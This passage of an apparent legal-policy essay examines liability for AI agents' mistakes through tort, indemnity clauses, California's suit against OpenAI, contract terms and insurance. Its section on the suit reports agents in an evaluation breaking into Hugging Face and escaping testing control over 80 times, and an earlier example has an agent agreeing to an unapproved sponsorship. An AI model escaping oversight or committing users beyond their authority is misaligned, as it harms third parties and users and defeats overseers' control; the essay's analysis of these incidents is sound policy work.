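The outsider then has to rely on tort, the law of wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what Comet does, but it left users exposed under Amazon's terms, as McCarthy describes. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a way to decide such cases. In its example, a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities at Davos, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship. A court would examine the agent's messages, the approvals and the warnings to find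 out whether the user had a meaningful chance to check the commitment. If the agent could make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, the developer, the company that deployed it, or the provider of one of its tools might be liable.

This proposal follows the general condition quite closely, because those companies can add the missing cap. It is harder to reconcile with UETA, which attributes an agent's acts to its user even if she reviewed nothing. A sponsor's lawyer would presumably rely on the contract, leaving the user to dispute the missing safeguards with the developer, whose terms may disclaim liability for them.

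Ordinary tort rules can also give the wrong incentive. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that a person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control they exercise over it, so an operator might escape liability by failing to control the agent at all. Kolt doubts that liability for careless selection or supervision should be limited to foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable.

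A developer's terms can't stop an outsider from suing it, but they can change who ends up paying. If the restaurant won damages from the developer, the developer could use its indemnity clause to claim them back from its customer. That might work if the customer were a large business, but the developer would recover little from a person with a few hundred dollars and would bear most of the loss itself. So, unlike such a customer's own losses, the outsider's loss gives the developer some reason to take care, as long as the outsider can identify the developer and afford to sue.

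### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General, 2026) relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct.

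OpenAI's terms of service do not block this suit. The agents were working for OpenAI itself, so it had no user to hold responsible, and California was enforcing its own laws, not a contract. Bonta argues that people and organisations that rely on connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. He is objecting to moving the loss onto people who never had a chance to negotiate.

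In the suit, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Outsiders could rarely enforce a company's general promise to be careful under contract law, but a state can treat that promise as deceptive if the company did not keep it.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. His first point may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate. The court has not yet decided whether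 they were inadequate.

If Bonta wins, the cost will fall on a company that can afford it and can change how it tests its models. But civil penalties would not compensate Hugging Face, which would need to bring its own claim. A state also has to choose its cases, and an attorney general is unlikely to sue over 50 bad orders a month at $80 each, even though thousands of small losses can add up to more than one large one.

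### The case for leaving losses to contract

One argument for letting contracts allocate losses is that users differ in how much protection they want to pay for. A developer that covers its users' losses has to charge more, and some users would rather check their own orders and pay less. A business that buys 10,000 components a day may want a guarantee, while a hobbyist may not. Contracts can offer both options, whereas a statute that makes every developer liable might eliminate the cheaper option or drive out small developers.

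Companies have sometimes accepted liability when no law required it. Proskauer's attorneys note that in 2023 the main providers of generative AI promised to protect their users against some intellectual-property claims over outputs, and they think competition might produce similar promises for agents. The 2023 promises are a good precedent, but a customer's lawyers could easily see the risk of a copyright suit and ask about it before signing, whereas a shopper is much less likely to ask about a loss that averages 4 cents an order.

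Contracts can also change faster than legislation. Visa's new rules are dated 24 October 2026. The British Treasury's consultation on payments by agents had closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no published response by 16 November. Speed is useful while agents change every few months, but it also favours whoever writes the terms. All six chat services that Pandit and colleagues studied could change what they provided without notice, and a consumer who disliked new terms had 30 days to accept them or leave.

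Insurance could pay for losses that a small developer can't cover. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. A single mistake like the one Air Canada's chatbot made would not necessarily qualify. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched that year, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. These audits can reduce harm directly, because a developer has to find and fix faults before it is insured.

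Three other insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Since January 2026, standard policy wording in the United States has included optional exclusions for generative AI. A developer's ordinary liability insurance may therefore not cover its agent's mistakes.

Where insurance is available, a well-priced policy would preserve the developer's incentive to run the checks in the example. If the premium were 20 per cent above the expected loss, it would be $4,800 a month without the checks and $2,400 with them, so the developer would save $2,400 by spending $1,000. But if the developer's terms have already put the loss on users, it has nothing to insure, and no shopper will buy insurance against losing 4 cents an order.
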